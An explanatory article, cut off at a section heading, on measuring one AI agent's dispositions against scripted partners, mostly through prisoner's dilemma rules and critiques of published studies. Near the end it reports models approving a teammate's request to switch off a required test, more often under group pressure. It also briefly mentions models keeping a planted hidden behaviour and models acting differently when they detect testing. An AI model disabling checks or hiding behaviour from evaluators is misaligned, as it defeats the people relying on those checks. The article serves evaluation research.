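# Testing One AI Agent with Scripted Partners: Methods and Validity

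## Why a group's result does not show what one agent tends to do

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Developers increasingly run several agents together, for example to divide up a software project, negotiate over a shared budget or exchange information. People who evaluate such groups mostly record a joint result, such as the number of tasks finished or the share of games won. That result may be all that matters to whoever runs the group, but it is much less useful for learning how one particular model behaves towards others, because every member affected it.

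One remedy is to replace all but one member of the group with partners the evaluator controls, then observe the remaining agent. The partners can be fixed rules, optimal policies or agents that someone else trained. This approach has its own difficulties, but it is based on a fairly precise point about what a joint result does not show, and explaining that point requires some terms.

### Terms

The *tested agent* is the one agent whose behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. Every other agent in the task is a *partner*, whether it helps, competes or does some of both. A *policy* is a rule, written or learned, that gives an agent's action for each history, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. If a policy involves chance, it gives a probability for each action.

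A *scripted partner* follows a policy that the evaluator fixes in advance. Its moves can still differ from run to run, for example if the policy is to copy the tested agent's last move. An *oracle* is a policy or single action that is optimal for the task. Evaluators use it to replace an agent or as an upper bound on the score.

*Self-play* means evaluating an agent with copies of itself or with partners from its own training run. (The term also refers to a training method in which one learner controls all the players.) *Cross-play* pairs agents produced separately by different people or training runs.

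Much of the method comes from two overlapping research problems. *Ad hoc teamwork* is the problem of building one agent that works well with unfamiliar teammates it cannot control. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed it to the AI community as an open challenge in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. *Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of finding training methods whose independently trained agents work together the first time they meet. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. Hu and colleagues draw a different distinction. Their agents get no time to learn about a partner during play, but they can count on the partner's designer having also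 prepared it for strangers.

### Equal scores from unequal behaviour

The *prisoner's dilemma* is the standard small example of a joint result with two authors. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, the first number in each cell going to the row player, the game looks like this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
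|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets more by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, which is less than the 3 each would get if both cooperated.

Suppose one player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a general formula for the first player's expected payoff, which with these numbers is 1 − p + 4q − pq. If the partner switches from never cooperating to always cooperating, the first player's expected score rises by 3 to 4 points. If the first player makes the same switch, it falls by only 1 to 2. A player's score therefore depends more on the partner's behavior than on the player's own. The expected total of both scores,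 2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq, doesn't separate the two players' behavior either, because it stays the same if p and q trade places. A total of 5 in one round means that one player cooperated and the other defected, but you can't tell from the total which player did which.

Self-play pairs an agent with a copy of itself, which removes the question of who did what but can hide differences between agents. Suppose one agent always cooperates, and another cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Each earns 3 points in every round when paired with its own copy. With a partner that always defects, the first agent earns 0 in every round, while the second earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round.

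In a second example, two agents have no conflict of interest, and each sometimes needs help from the other. An agent asks for help with probability r when it needs it, and gives help with probability f when asked. The pair's score is the average chance that a need gets met, (r₁f₂ + r₂f₁)/2. Model A always asks but only sometimes helps (r = 1, f = 0.4). Model B always helps but only sometimes asks (r = 0.4, f = 1).

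| Partner | Model A's pair scores | Model B's pair scores |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The other model | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Always helps, never asks | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Always asks, never helps | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Always asks and always helps | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In self-play the score is r times f, so all agents for which that product is 0.4 get the same score. Mixing the models raises the score to 0.58, although neither behaves any differently, because A readily asks for help and B readily gives it. The models are not equally cooperative, but someone who saw only the first two rows might think they are. That reader might also conclude that diversity is good for teams, which is true of this pair, but for a reason that can't be worked out from the scores.

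The partner that always helps shows how often each model asks, and the partner that always asks shows how often each model helps, so those two rows distinguish A from B. The partner in the last row is also scripted, but it does everything right, and the models tie again because the score mixes both behaviours. A script therefore isolates a behaviour only if nothing else can change the score. Otherwise, the evaluator has to count requests and replies directly. The example simplifies a real task from *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), which automated first one side of the exchange and then the other.

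Language models show the same ambiguity in practice. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had five commercial models play a game about a shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses all their remaining units with a probability that the experimenters set. In self-play, groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and groups of Grok 4.20 both reached the target every time. The Gemini players kept an expected 20 units each, but the Grok players kept only 5 because they went on contributing after the pool had reached the target. An evaluator who looks at contributions as well as success can see this difference, but still can't tell what rule produced it. As Huynh and colleagues point out, copies of a model that weighs the stakes can produce the same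 play as copies of a model that follows a fixed rule.

### Disposition as a response function

In all these cases, the evaluator wants to measure a *disposition*, which is how an agent tends to act across a stated range of situations and partners, given that it is able to act otherwise. A disposition is most usefully written as a function from the partner's behaviour to the tested agent's behaviour. On a graph of this function, an agent that always cooperates produces a flat line, while one that copies its partner's last move produces a rising line. The two lines meet where the partner always cooperates, and self-play tests the agents only at that point.

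Most work on AI *propensities*, meaning what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do, uses a slightly different picture. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) places each model at a single point θ on a scale, such as risk aversion. Each test item has a lower and an upper limit, and the model probably succeeds if θ lies between them. The chance of success is proportional to σ(a(θ − lower)) · σ(a(upper − θ)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve and a sets how sharp the limits are. Too much of a tendency can therefore do as much harm as too little, which is not true of a capability. One number may well be enough to describe risk aversion, but it seems too little to describe conduct towards others. The paper itself objects to summary scores that shift with the mix of situations in a benchmark, and when the situations are partners,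 the average depends on which partners are included.

Huynh and colleagues' data show how much the average can hide. Besides self-play, they seated each model with five scripted partners. In one version the partners never contributed, so the target was out of reach. In another they always gave the maximum, so the pool filled up without help. In both versions the model does best by contributing nothing. The table gives the mean number of units, out of 40, that one copy of each model paid in. (The self-play column covers a low and a high risk level and the other two cover five levels, but for every model except Grok the risk made little difference.)

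| Model | With its own copies | Partners never contribute | Partners always give the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

Each row gives three points on a response function, enough for a rough sketch. When grouped with copies of themselves, four of the five models look nearly the same. But with partners who contribute nothing, GPT-5.6 Luna cuts its contribution by more than half, while Qwen3-235B raises its contribution by more than half.

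Researchers can also estimate a response function from a live group, by recording how often agents cooperate after different numbers of their neighbours have cooperated. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) did this in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, using a prisoner's dilemma on a network that human volunteers had played in an earlier experiment. Out of nine models, they picked Llama 4, whose overall level of cooperation was closest to the human one. Groups of Llama 4 agents reproduced the early decline in cooperation and the later levelling off, but the agents' individual response curves did not match the human ones. On a regular grid, the curve for agents that had just defected sloped the opposite way from the human curve. The two populations reached roughly the same collective result through what the paper calls "different local response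 functions".

In a live group, nobody assigns the neighbours' behaviour. An agent surrounded by cooperators may have treated its neighbours well ten rounds earlier, so a curve from such a group can mix the agent's response with a history the agent helped to create. Fixing the partners is an experimental intervention, in which the evaluator sets the partners' behaviour and records the agent's response.

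A short calculation shows why this works. The probability of a whole run is a product over its steps. At each step there is one factor for the tested agent's action given the history, one for the partner's action given the history, and one for how the environment responds. Put a different tested agent in the same seat, with the same partner and the same task, and divide the first product by the second. The partner's factors and the environment's factors cancel, and what remains is

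∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / π′(aₜ | hₜ),

where π and π′ are the policies of the two tested agents, aₜ is the action at step t and hₜ the history up to that point. Any systematic difference between the two sets of runs must come from the agents in the seat. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, use the same cancellation to estimate from old recordings how a new policy would perform, and they state what it requires. The teammates' choice in a given situation must not depend on which policy the tested agent follows, and the teammates' rules must not change between one set of runs and the other.

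In self-play, the environment's factors still cancel but the partner's do not, because the partner changes along with the tested agent. A language model with frozen weights would satisfy both conditions about as well as a script does, but with a script the evaluator knows the partner's rule and so can say what the tested agent was responding to. For example, Qwen3-235B's self-play groups reached the target in only 2% of games, which might have happened because each copy was reacting to the others. Huynh and colleagues then seated one copy with five scripted partners that contributed a fair share of 2 units in every round. The model matched them for nine rounds and contributed nothing in the tenth, and nearly every game fell short of the target by that one contribution. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in the same seat, reached the target every time.

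Testing with scripted partners shows the agent's policy only for the inputs the evaluator tried. A partner that always cooperates never betrays the agent, so no number of runs with it will show how the agent responds to betrayal. More runs only make the estimates for the tested inputs more precise. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues more generally that two systems can be indistinguishable throughout an evaluation and still differ in disposition. The paper cites experiments from 2024 in which models with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour kept it through several kinds of further training. A gap between tested and untested behaviour can therefore be deliberate, but more often it probably remains because nobody tried the partner that would have exposed it.

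### Competence, conventions and beliefs

Even if the intervention is clean and model A really grants only 40% of requests, that does not show that A is disposed to refuse.

An agent may also be unable to comply. *Competence* is the ability to carry out the actions that a task requires. An agent that loses track of requests, or sends replies in a format the system rejects, will have a low f even if it is willing to comply. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues addressed this by writing test questions so easy that ability should not limit the score. Huynh and colleagues asked their models, in separate calls, whether paying the fair share or keeping everything would earn more on average. Three of the five mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the level of risk, but their play hardly changed. Ignorance is therefore a less likely explanation for those three, though a correct answer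 does not prove that the model made the same calculation during play.

Or the two agents may follow different conventions. A *convention* is an arbitrary shared practice that works only if the partner follows it too. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of which side of the road to drive on. Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a point if they pull the same one. The strangers have no way to tell the levers apart, so the best they can expect is 0.1 points. If one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1, both should choose it, since it is the only lever they can pick out without prior agreement. Agents trained in self-play never choose it. Each pair independently settles on one of the levers that pay a full point, and its agents then fail with partners from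 other training runs.

The effect is large in Hanabi, a richer card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints, with a maximum score of 25. One type of agent that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 23.97 points with its training partner and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. In one mismatched pair, the first agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second took the hint as an instruction to play its second card. Both agents were competent, and neither had a reason to sabotage the other because all players receive the same score. An evaluator who saw only the score of 2.52 could easily have blamed the agent. Hu and colleagues raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.32 by training agents against randomly relabelled versions of their partners. However, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved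 in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that agents trained this way can still break ties between equally good solutions in incompatible ways.

Beliefs about the partner are the third complication. Nobody told the models in the shared-risk game that their partners were following scripts, so a model that paid early beside partners who gave nothing may have been reasonably testing whether they would reciprocate. Huynh and colleagues therefore put more weight on payments made after the outcome was settled, when no belief about the partners could justify paying more. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna paid almost nothing at that stage beside partners who never contributed, while Qwen3-235B still paid 12.1 units per game and Grok 4.20 paid 11.1. Interpreting these late payments still requires an assumption about competence, because the prompt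 did not display the running total and some of the payments may be arithmetic errors.

### The form of a testable claim

An experiment with scripted partners can test a claim only if the claim specifies the behaviour, the partners, the instructions and the comparison. It cannot confirm or refute a claim as general as "Model A is uncooperative".

To compare two ad hoc teammates, Stone and colleagues' evaluator draws a task from a stated domain and a team from a stated pool of agents, removes one member at random, and runs the task once with each candidate in the empty place. After many repetitions, the candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc team player "in domain D over the set of possible teammates A". This result applies to that domain and pool, and a different pool could reverse the ranking. Because the procedure compares team scores, it measures how useful an agent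 is, but the scores can't be used to identify which of its behaviours made it useful. To learn about a disposition, the evaluator has to measure a specific behaviour, such as the share of requests the agent grants, instead of the team score.

The procedure also predates agents that take instructions in plain language, and for current models the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. *EigenBench* (2025), a method in which language models judge one another's values, combined five models with five persona prompts. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in the resulting scores and the model for 21%. Huynh and colleagues tested the effect of a single addition to the prompt, with the risk set to zero so that paying in could benefit nobody. Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 18.0 units under neutral wording, but only 0.3 when the prompt also said that only the player's own payoff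 mattered. The same addition reduced Grok 4.20's contribution from 39.8 to 36.7. Whether Claude Haiku 4.5 pays into pools that need no money therefore depends on the prompt.

An agent's result can be compared with that of another agent in the same seat or with that of an oracle, which plays optimally. Comparison with an oracle shows how close the agent came to the best possible result, but the evaluator must be able to work out the optimum. Huynh and colleagues could do so by trying every possible sequence of ten moves against a known script. The models played exactly optimally in 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the optimal play was to pay the fair share, which most of the models tended to do anyway.

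In the asking-and-helping example, suppose models A and B are each told to maximise the pair's total and face a partner that asks whenever it needs help and never gives any. A claim in the right form would state these conditions and report that A grants 40% of requests and B grants all of them. A second evaluator could repeat that test and get a different number. The claim does not cover how A would treat a partner that had helped it first.

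## Choosing the rule the partner follows

To see how an agent treats a partner that helped it first, the evaluator has to script a partner that helps first. Most of what researchers know about choosing a partner's rule comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play several rounds and can react to each other's earlier moves. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments between simple rules for this game, and people who test language models largely reuse the rules from those tournaments. But a rule that does well in a tournament can be poor at distinguishing between agents.

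### The usual rules

Most of the rules depend only on the previous round. A round has four possible outcomes, so each of these rules consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating next, one for each outcome. In the table, CD means the partner cooperated and the tested agent defected in the previous round, and DC means the reverse. The last two columns give the points a tested agent would earn over ten rounds by always cooperating or always defecting, with the same payoffs as in the previous section (5, 3, 1 and 0). Where a rule involves chance, the points are averages.

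| Partner's rule | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 50 |
| Always defect | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Random | either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 14 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 10 |
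| Generous tit-for-tat | C | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 30 | 17.6 |
| Grim trigger | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 14 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Strong extortion | D | 0.692 | 0 | 0.538 | 0 | 16.8 | 10 |
| Strong generosity | C | 1 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.364 | 30 | 24.7 |

Most of these definitions follow *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), in which language models played in tournaments against ten classic rules. The last two rows come from *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how language models behave towards fair and unfair partners.

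A partner that always cooperates shows whether the agent takes advantage of a player that never retaliates. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, print one such game in full. The tested agent, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, cooperated for seven rounds, then defected for the remaining 23.

A partner that always defects shows how soon the agent stops cooperating when it gets nothing back, but gives the agent no chance to forgive. Evaluators also use this partner to check that a model is reading the history. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) used it to decide how many past rounds to show the models, assuming that defection was the only logical reply once the pattern was clear. This check is a sensible test of comprehension, but it favours a prompt under which models defect, so the paper's later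 results for very hostile partners are not quite independent of the check.

A random partner's moves never depend on what the agent did. Over enough rounds the agent meets both cooperation and defection in no particular order, which makes it easy to estimate a response function. Tit-for-tat, its generous variant and grim trigger respond to the agent's moves, and against them always cooperating earns 30 points while always defecting earns 14 to 18. An agent that keeps defecting against them is short-sighted, wrong about the partner or interested in something other than its own score. Grim trigger mainly shows whether the agent ever defects first, since after that it always defects. Generous tit-for-tat occasionally cooperates after a defection, so it also shows whether an agent will return to cooperation after a run of mutual defection.

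A win-stay, lose-shift partner repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. At these payoffs, the tested agent earns 30 points whether it always cooperates or always defects, but the partner earns 30 if the agent cooperates and 5 if it defects. This partner could help show whether an agent cares how the other side does, because the agent's own score gives it no reason to prefer one of those two strategies over the other. The agent would have to play for a while to notice this, though.

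The extortionate and generous rules are *zero-determinant* strategies, which tie the two players' long-run average scores together. Both reward cooperation, but only the generous rule divides the gains fairly. Under strong extortion, the partner's average exceeds 1 point a round by three times as much as the agent's does, so an agent that always cooperates averages 1.9 points and its partner 3.7. Under strong generosity, if the agent's average falls short of 3 points a round, the partner's falls short by three times as much.

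### Rules that cannot tell agents apart

Suppose the tested agents also follow simple rules. The next table shows how many times each agent cooperates in ten rounds against different partners. Two of the partners play fixed sequences. One defects only in round 3, and the other defects only in rounds 3 and 6.

| Tested agent | Always cooperate, or tit-for-tat | Always defect | Random (average) | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Defects in round 3 | Defects in rounds 3 and 6 |
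|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat player | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Grim player | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift player | 10 | 5 | 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Tit-for-tat, the most famous rule, can't be used to distinguish between any of these four agents. None of them defects first, so a tit-for-tat partner never defects either, and both players cooperate in every round. An evaluator who used only this partner would give the same score to an agent that never retaliates and an agent that never forgives.

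If the tested agent defects only in round 3 of a ten-round game, an unconditional cooperator still cooperates 10 times. A tit-for-tat partner defects once in response and cooperates 9 times, while a grim partner never cooperates again and totals 3. A win-stay, lose-shift partner also totals 3, but for a different reason. It switches to defection after round 3, earns 5 points because the agent has gone back to cooperating, and so keeps defecting. If the agent defects again in round 6, this partner earns only 1 point and switches back to cooperation. The four totals then all differ, at 10, 8, 3 and 7 in the same order.

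Real models are noisier than this. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, ran 250 games between Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, and partners that defected at random with a set probability. Even with the same prompt and a partner that never defected, Mixtral almost never defected in some games and defected more than 60% of the time in others. An evaluator who ran only one game per partner would therefore learn very little about this model, however well chosen the partner was.

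Changing the partner's rule can also reverse a ranking. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared six language models with human players at rock-paper-scissors against two scripted bots. One bot repeats a winning move and, after a loss, plays whatever would have beaten its own last move. Against this bot, the models won an average of 4.5 more rounds than they lost, and the people won 2.0 more. The other bot repeats a losing move and, after a win, plays whatever its last move would have beaten. Against this second bot, the people won an average of 6.4 more rounds than they lost, while the models lost 6.4 more than they won. Testing with either bot alone would have supported a confident but wrong conclusion about who is better at exploiting a predictable opponent.

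### Fixed sequences and reactive rules

A partner that plays a fixed sequence makes the same moves whatever the tested agent does, so every model gets the same stimulus. Under a reactive rule, the partner's moves depend on what the model has done. In a ten-round game, tit-for-tat cooperates ten times with a model that always cooperates but only once with a model that always defects. Two models with nearly the same disposition can therefore end up behaving differently, because one early defection starts a cycle of retaliation in one game that never starts in the other.

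Affonso (2026) overlooks the difference in the largest study to use scripted partners of this kind, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. The study tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, with 13 scripted opponents for the prisoner's dilemma. The supplementary notes describe the opponents' behaviour as identical across models, "eliminating confounding from opponent adaptation". But only three of the 13 rules (always cooperate, always defect and random) ignore what the model does. The other ten react to it, so the opponents' behaviour can differ between models. Affonso also calls all 13 rules deterministic, although random and generous tit-for-tat involve chance.

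Affonso's counts show how much the scripted partners' moves can differ from one model to another. Nine of the newer models played only against scripts, once for each combination of game and script. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 each played 90 ten-round cooperation games, which gives 810 rounds per model after excluding the first round of each game. The partner had cooperated in the previous round in 588 of those rounds for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but in only 430 for GPT-5.3.

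| | Partner had just cooperated | Model then cooperated | Partner had just defected | Model then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 588 rounds | 91.7% | 222 rounds | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.3 | 430 rounds | 34.0% | 380 rounds | 1.8% |

Over these rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 68% of the time and GPT-5.3 19%, a gap of 49 percentage points. If partners had cooperated with both models as often as they did with GPT-5.3, and each model had kept its own response rates, the gap would have been 32 points. If partners had instead cooperated with both as often as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it would have been 43 points. So between 6 and 17 points of the gap came from differences in how partners treated the two models, which the models' own behavior caused.

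Affonso's claim is still partly right. Because both models faced the same rules, the partner's factors cancel as in the previous section's calculation, and any systematic difference in the results comes from the model being tested. But the results combine how a model responds with the consequences of its earlier responses. This combined figure may be preferable for predicting how a negotiation will turn out, but assessing the model's disposition requires the response rates, and even those depend on more of the history than the partner's last move.

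Another problem with Affonso's headline result is that it compares models that faced different partners. Affonso reports that cooperation varies 48-fold, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude Opus 4.6 played only scripts, while GPT-5 Nano also played itself and 15 other models. GPT-5 Nano would probably have scored low anyway, since it cooperated after only 2.1% of its partners' cooperative moves.

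Affonso calls a model a grudge-holder, and likens it to grim trigger, if it usually returns cooperation but cooperates after fewer than 3% of defections. A perfect tit-for-tat player would get the same label, because it always returns cooperation and never cooperates after a defection. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ in what they do once the partner goes back to cooperating. Against the partner that defects only in round 3, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in all eight rounds that follow a cooperative move by the partner, and a grim trigger player cooperates in two of them. Affonso also applies the labels inconsistently. GPT-4.1 cooperated after 72.2% of cooperative moves and 1.5% of defections, which fits the grudge-holder definition, but the table lists it as a strict reciprocator.

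Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14.3% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22.2% of the time after its partner defected. A model that mostly defected but leaned slightly towards win-stay, lose-shift would produce this pattern, although Affonso says it matches no known heuristic. Win-stay, lose-shift keeps defecting after it has exploited a cooperating partner, and tries cooperation after mutual defection. To check this explanation, an evaluator would have to sort the rounds by the model's own last move as well as the partner's.

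A reactive partner can also stop being informative partway through a game. Das and Dube showed their model the ten most recent rounds. Once those rounds were all mutual defection, a tit-for-tat partner looked the same as one that always defects, and the model increasingly mistook it for one. Strong extortion has the same weakness from the first round. It opens with a defection and never cooperates after a round in which the agent defected, so an agent that always defects sees only defection.

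In the main experiments, Chojnacki avoided both problems by giving small open models each of the 64 possible three-round histories, instead of having them play those rounds, and looking only at the fourth move. Every model then responds to the same past moves, both the partner's and those presented as its own. However, some of these histories contain moves the model would never have made, and the number of histories grows quickly with length, reaching 262,144 for nine rounds. A less demanding compromise is to run a reactive partner as usual and compare two models only in rounds where they have reached the same history.

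When the partner follows a fixed sequence, the agent's moves have no effect on the partner, so defecting earns more in every round. An agent that works this out has a reason to defect that is unrelated to how it treats others in general, and collecting more data doesn't fix this problem.

### What a defection means

Against a partner that always cooperates, a model earns 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the prompt instructs the model to maximise its own score, defecting follows the instruction. If the prompt instructs it to maximise the joint total, defecting lowers that total from 6 to 5 and is a mistake or a refusal. If the prompt sets no goal, defecting is some evidence of the model's default behaviour. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Google's Gemini models as "strategically ruthless", partly because the models exploited cooperative opponents, but the prompt had instructed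 every model to maximise its total score. Affonso's example prompt lists the points but sets no goal, so the two studies' cooperation rates do not measure quite the same thing. Phelps and Russell (2025) studied the instructions themselves by giving GPT-3.5 different prompts for a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The same ambiguity affects the best-known test of forgiveness, in which the partner defects in the first round and cooperates in every later one. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, paired GPT-4 with such a partner. According to the 2023 preprint of the same title, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. When the experimenters told it in advance what the partner would do, it defected throughout, as a score-maximiser would. When they told it that the other player could make mistakes, it went back to cooperating from round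 3, although the partner's moves were the same. The preprint includes the caveat that defecting may simply have been the way to earn the most points. Even so, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes GPT-4 as "a particularly unforgiving player".

A small change to the partner would separate the two explanations. In a ten-round game where the agent opens by cooperating, an agent that holds a grudge earns 45 points against the original partner, and one that forgives earns 27. An agent that holds a grudge and an agent that maximizes its points would therefore make the same moves. Suspicious tit-for-tat also opens with a defection, but then copies the agent's previous move. Against this partner, an agent that holds a grudge earns 13 points and one that forgives earns 27. An agent that still refuses to cooperate either accepts a lower score or has misread the partner.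 The evaluator can check for a misreading by telling the agent the partner's rule.

Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play against partners that cooperated at random. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds at each of several cooperation rates, and was told to get as many points as possible in the long run. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do and were especially forgiving when the partner defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the partner always cooperated. These models are now several generations old, but later studies still use the design.

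If a partner cooperates with probability α regardless of what the agent does, defecting earns 1 + α points more per round than cooperating. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 therefore did badly at the task they were given, unless they were treating the partner as one that might reciprocate. Llama 3 followed the instructions more closely, but it didn't exploit the partner that always cooperated, where defecting would have gained it the most, so a simple aim of maximizing points doesn't explain its play. Fontana and colleagues also quizzed the models on the rules and the history, and the models answered most types of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time, so misunderstanding the game probably doesn't explain their play either.

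Jung and colleagues tried to measure directly how sensitive a model is to its partner's character. They subtracted the model's cooperation rate with extortionate partners from its rate with generous ones. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds with each of four partners, a strong and a mild version of each kind. Qwen3-8B scored +0.53, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model +0.33, Gemma 3 12B +0.07, Olmo 3 7B +0.02 and Llama 3.1 8B −0.12. A score near zero can come from cooperating with everybody or from defecting against everybody. Jung and colleagues interpret the scores of Gemma and Llama, which were trained mainly to follow instructions, as "passive compliance" that leaves these models open to exploitation.

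But the prompt told the models to maximise their total points, and always cooperating earns more than always defecting with both kinds of partner. Under strong extortion, always cooperating earns about 1.9 points a round and always defecting earns 1. Under strong generosity, the figures are 3 and 2.2. A model that is good at maximising its points would therefore cooperate with both partners until near the end, and would score close to zero on the measure. To score high, a model has to give up points to punish an unfair partner, as people often do. The measure is better described as willingness to punish unfairness, which a developer may or may not want more of in an AI agent.

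The experiment also included a one-sentence reminder that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total. The reminder raised Qwen3-8B's score from +0.53 to +0.80, mostly because the model kept cooperating with the generous partners. With the extortionate partners, cooperation collapsed with or without the reminder. The model may have been punishing them, or it may have stopped cooperating before it saw that they would respond.

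*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses four of the standard rules and counts an answer as a defection if the program can't read it after one retry, so a recorded defection may not be a choice. Affonso leaves out games with unreadable answers. The two conventions could lead to quite different conclusions about the character of a model that often gets the format wrong.

### Whether more prisoner's dilemma tests are worth running

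Some researchers think the approach has little left to offer. The Cooperative AI Foundation essay *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, gives four reasons. First, the games are too simple to generalise from, while in richer scenarios it is hard to separate cooperativeness from reasoning ability. Second, models react strongly to framing and have probably seen the classic games in training. Third, models are not very strategic, so apparent cooperation may be incompetence and give false reassurance. Fourth, models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

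Tilli proposes testing instead for specific properties, such as altruism, exploitability or keeping commitments even when doing so is disadvantageous, and separately studying how each property affects interactions between agents. Simulated dilemmas would then be used to check whether groups of agents with these properties behave as predicted.

The point about strategic ability is now the most out of date. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested four models against 15 scripted rock-paper-scissors bots that 411 people had also played, and the strongest models won more often than the people did. A model that can find and exploit a pattern in an opponent's moves is unlikely to cooperate in a ten-round game merely because it can't see the alternative. With such models, an evaluator is more likely to make the opposite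 error and mistake a correct calculation for bad character.

Several of the properties on Tilli's list also seem to require a scripted partner. Measuring exploitability, for instance, requires a partner that tries to exploit the agent in a known way. The four simple agents in the table above show how a dilemma can test for such properties. A model that forgives a single lapse should make about nine cooperative moves against a partner that defects once, while one that holds a grudge should make about three. The result can therefore contradict a hypothesis about the model, which an average cooperation rate over 13 opponents can't do. Evaluators can also change the payoffs and the story to make the game less familiar, though a model may still notice that it is being tested.

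The objection about generalisation is harder to answer. None of these experiments shows that a model that forgives one defection in a ten-round game will also forgive a supplier that delivers late, nor would running the same game with more models or rules.

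## Building a pool of partners and averaging over it

To make a broader claim about an agent, an evaluator has to vary the partner, and usually the task, and then combine the results. The partners included in the combined score are the *partner pool*. One partner is too few because an agent can respond very differently to the same request depending on who makes it.

In one software task from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), a teammate asks the tested model to approve switching off a required test. Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four, eight or sixteen teammates backed the request. The size of the group doesn't explain the rise, because the model approved in only 8% of runs with fifteen neutral teammates. Claude Fable 5.1 never approved for a single requester, but did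 so in 11% of runs when sixteen teammates backed the request. An evaluator who tested only a single requester would have reported that Fable 5.1 refuses this request.

### Where the partners come from

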